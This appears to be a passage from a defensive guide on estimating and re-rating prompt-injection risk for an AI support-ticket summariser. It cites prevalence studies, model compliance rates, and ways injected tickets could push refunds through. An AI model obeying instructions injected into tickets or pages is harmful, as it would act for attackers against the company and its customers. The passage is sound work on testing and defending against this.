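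In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections, and only 220 came from users' comments, the closest equivalent to a support ticket. Many of the injections tried to protect content, detect bots or promote a business. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, smaller models reading plain text complied most often, at 8%. Compliance was only 0.2–1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

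Google scanned the same public web archive and found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to deter bots, with few sophisticated attacks. But malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Both searches looked for known phrases, so they would miss unusual wording, and neither covered private channels such as email or support tickets.

The web rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate in tickets. Hidden manipulation was over 1,000 times as common in the CVs at hireEZ as injections were on web pages. Few of those CVs contained an instruction to a model, so the gap is smaller for injections alone, but job applicants also have much more to gain than most web authors. A customer who wants a refund is more like an applicant. The example assumed that 1% of tickets were hostile, and the company can check this by reading a random sample of its own tickets. If 300 tickets contained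 no hostile ones, 1% would probably be too high. Reading them would also catch plain lies, which a search for injection phrases would miss.

### When to rate again

Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on." A rating can go out of date even without a new attack, because the system around the component changes.

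| Event | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New consumer | A sales tool starts reading the summaries | The map and the marker test |
| New power for an old consumer | The staff assistant may now issue credits | The size of the loss, L |
| Shared account | Another bot starts posting as the helpdesk | Every rule that reacts to that account |
| Longer-lived store | The index keeps tickets for ten years instead of one | The store's q, including for text already in it |
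| Removed human check | Small refunds no longer need the supervisor | Every path that ended at the supervisor |
| Changed model | The company switches to a cheaper summariser | p for that model, and q for whatever reads its text |

The summariser's owner may not hear about most of these changes, because other teams make them. A yearly review would be too slow, since Google's repository gained a second dangerous path over a weekend. One remedy is to make every team request access before it can read the summaries, which also produces a list of who uses them.

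Suppliers can also change models and tools without notice. In 50 of 112 batches in Yang's study, a provider ran a different version of one judge than the version requested. In 36 of those batches, the only trace was a version field saved with each reply, so the company should save that field. Schneider warns that a tool's description can be harmless at approval but malicious a week later. The company can store the approved description and block the tool if the description changes.

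Schneider also suggests recalculating the risk with one control switched off. Anyone who proposes removing the payment check to speed up refunds would then see how much that would raise the expected loss.

After a change, the company should rerun the whole test set, not just the cases that failed last time. With another type of forgery in Wang and Mannby's experiment, Haiku 4.5 got 22 facts wrong when working alone and 20 wrong when reporting to Opus 5. Only five facts were wrong in both setups.

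### Signs that a rating was wrong

Some warning signs may appear before any large loss. A marker may turn up in a system that isn't on the map, or an unlisted team may complain when the summaries change format. Refunds may cluster just below the approval limit. Summaries may mention approvals that no supervisor recorded, or the payment check may suddenly reject more requests.

The company can also compare the number of compromises it finds with its estimate, which in the example is four a year. If compromises occur independently, there is only about a 2% chance of nine or more, so finding nine would suggest that N or p was too low, or that customers were copying a trick that worked. The chance of none is also about 2%, so finding none would suggest that the estimate was too high or that nobody was checking for compromises. Comparing a sample of summaries with the original tickets would help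 to show which.
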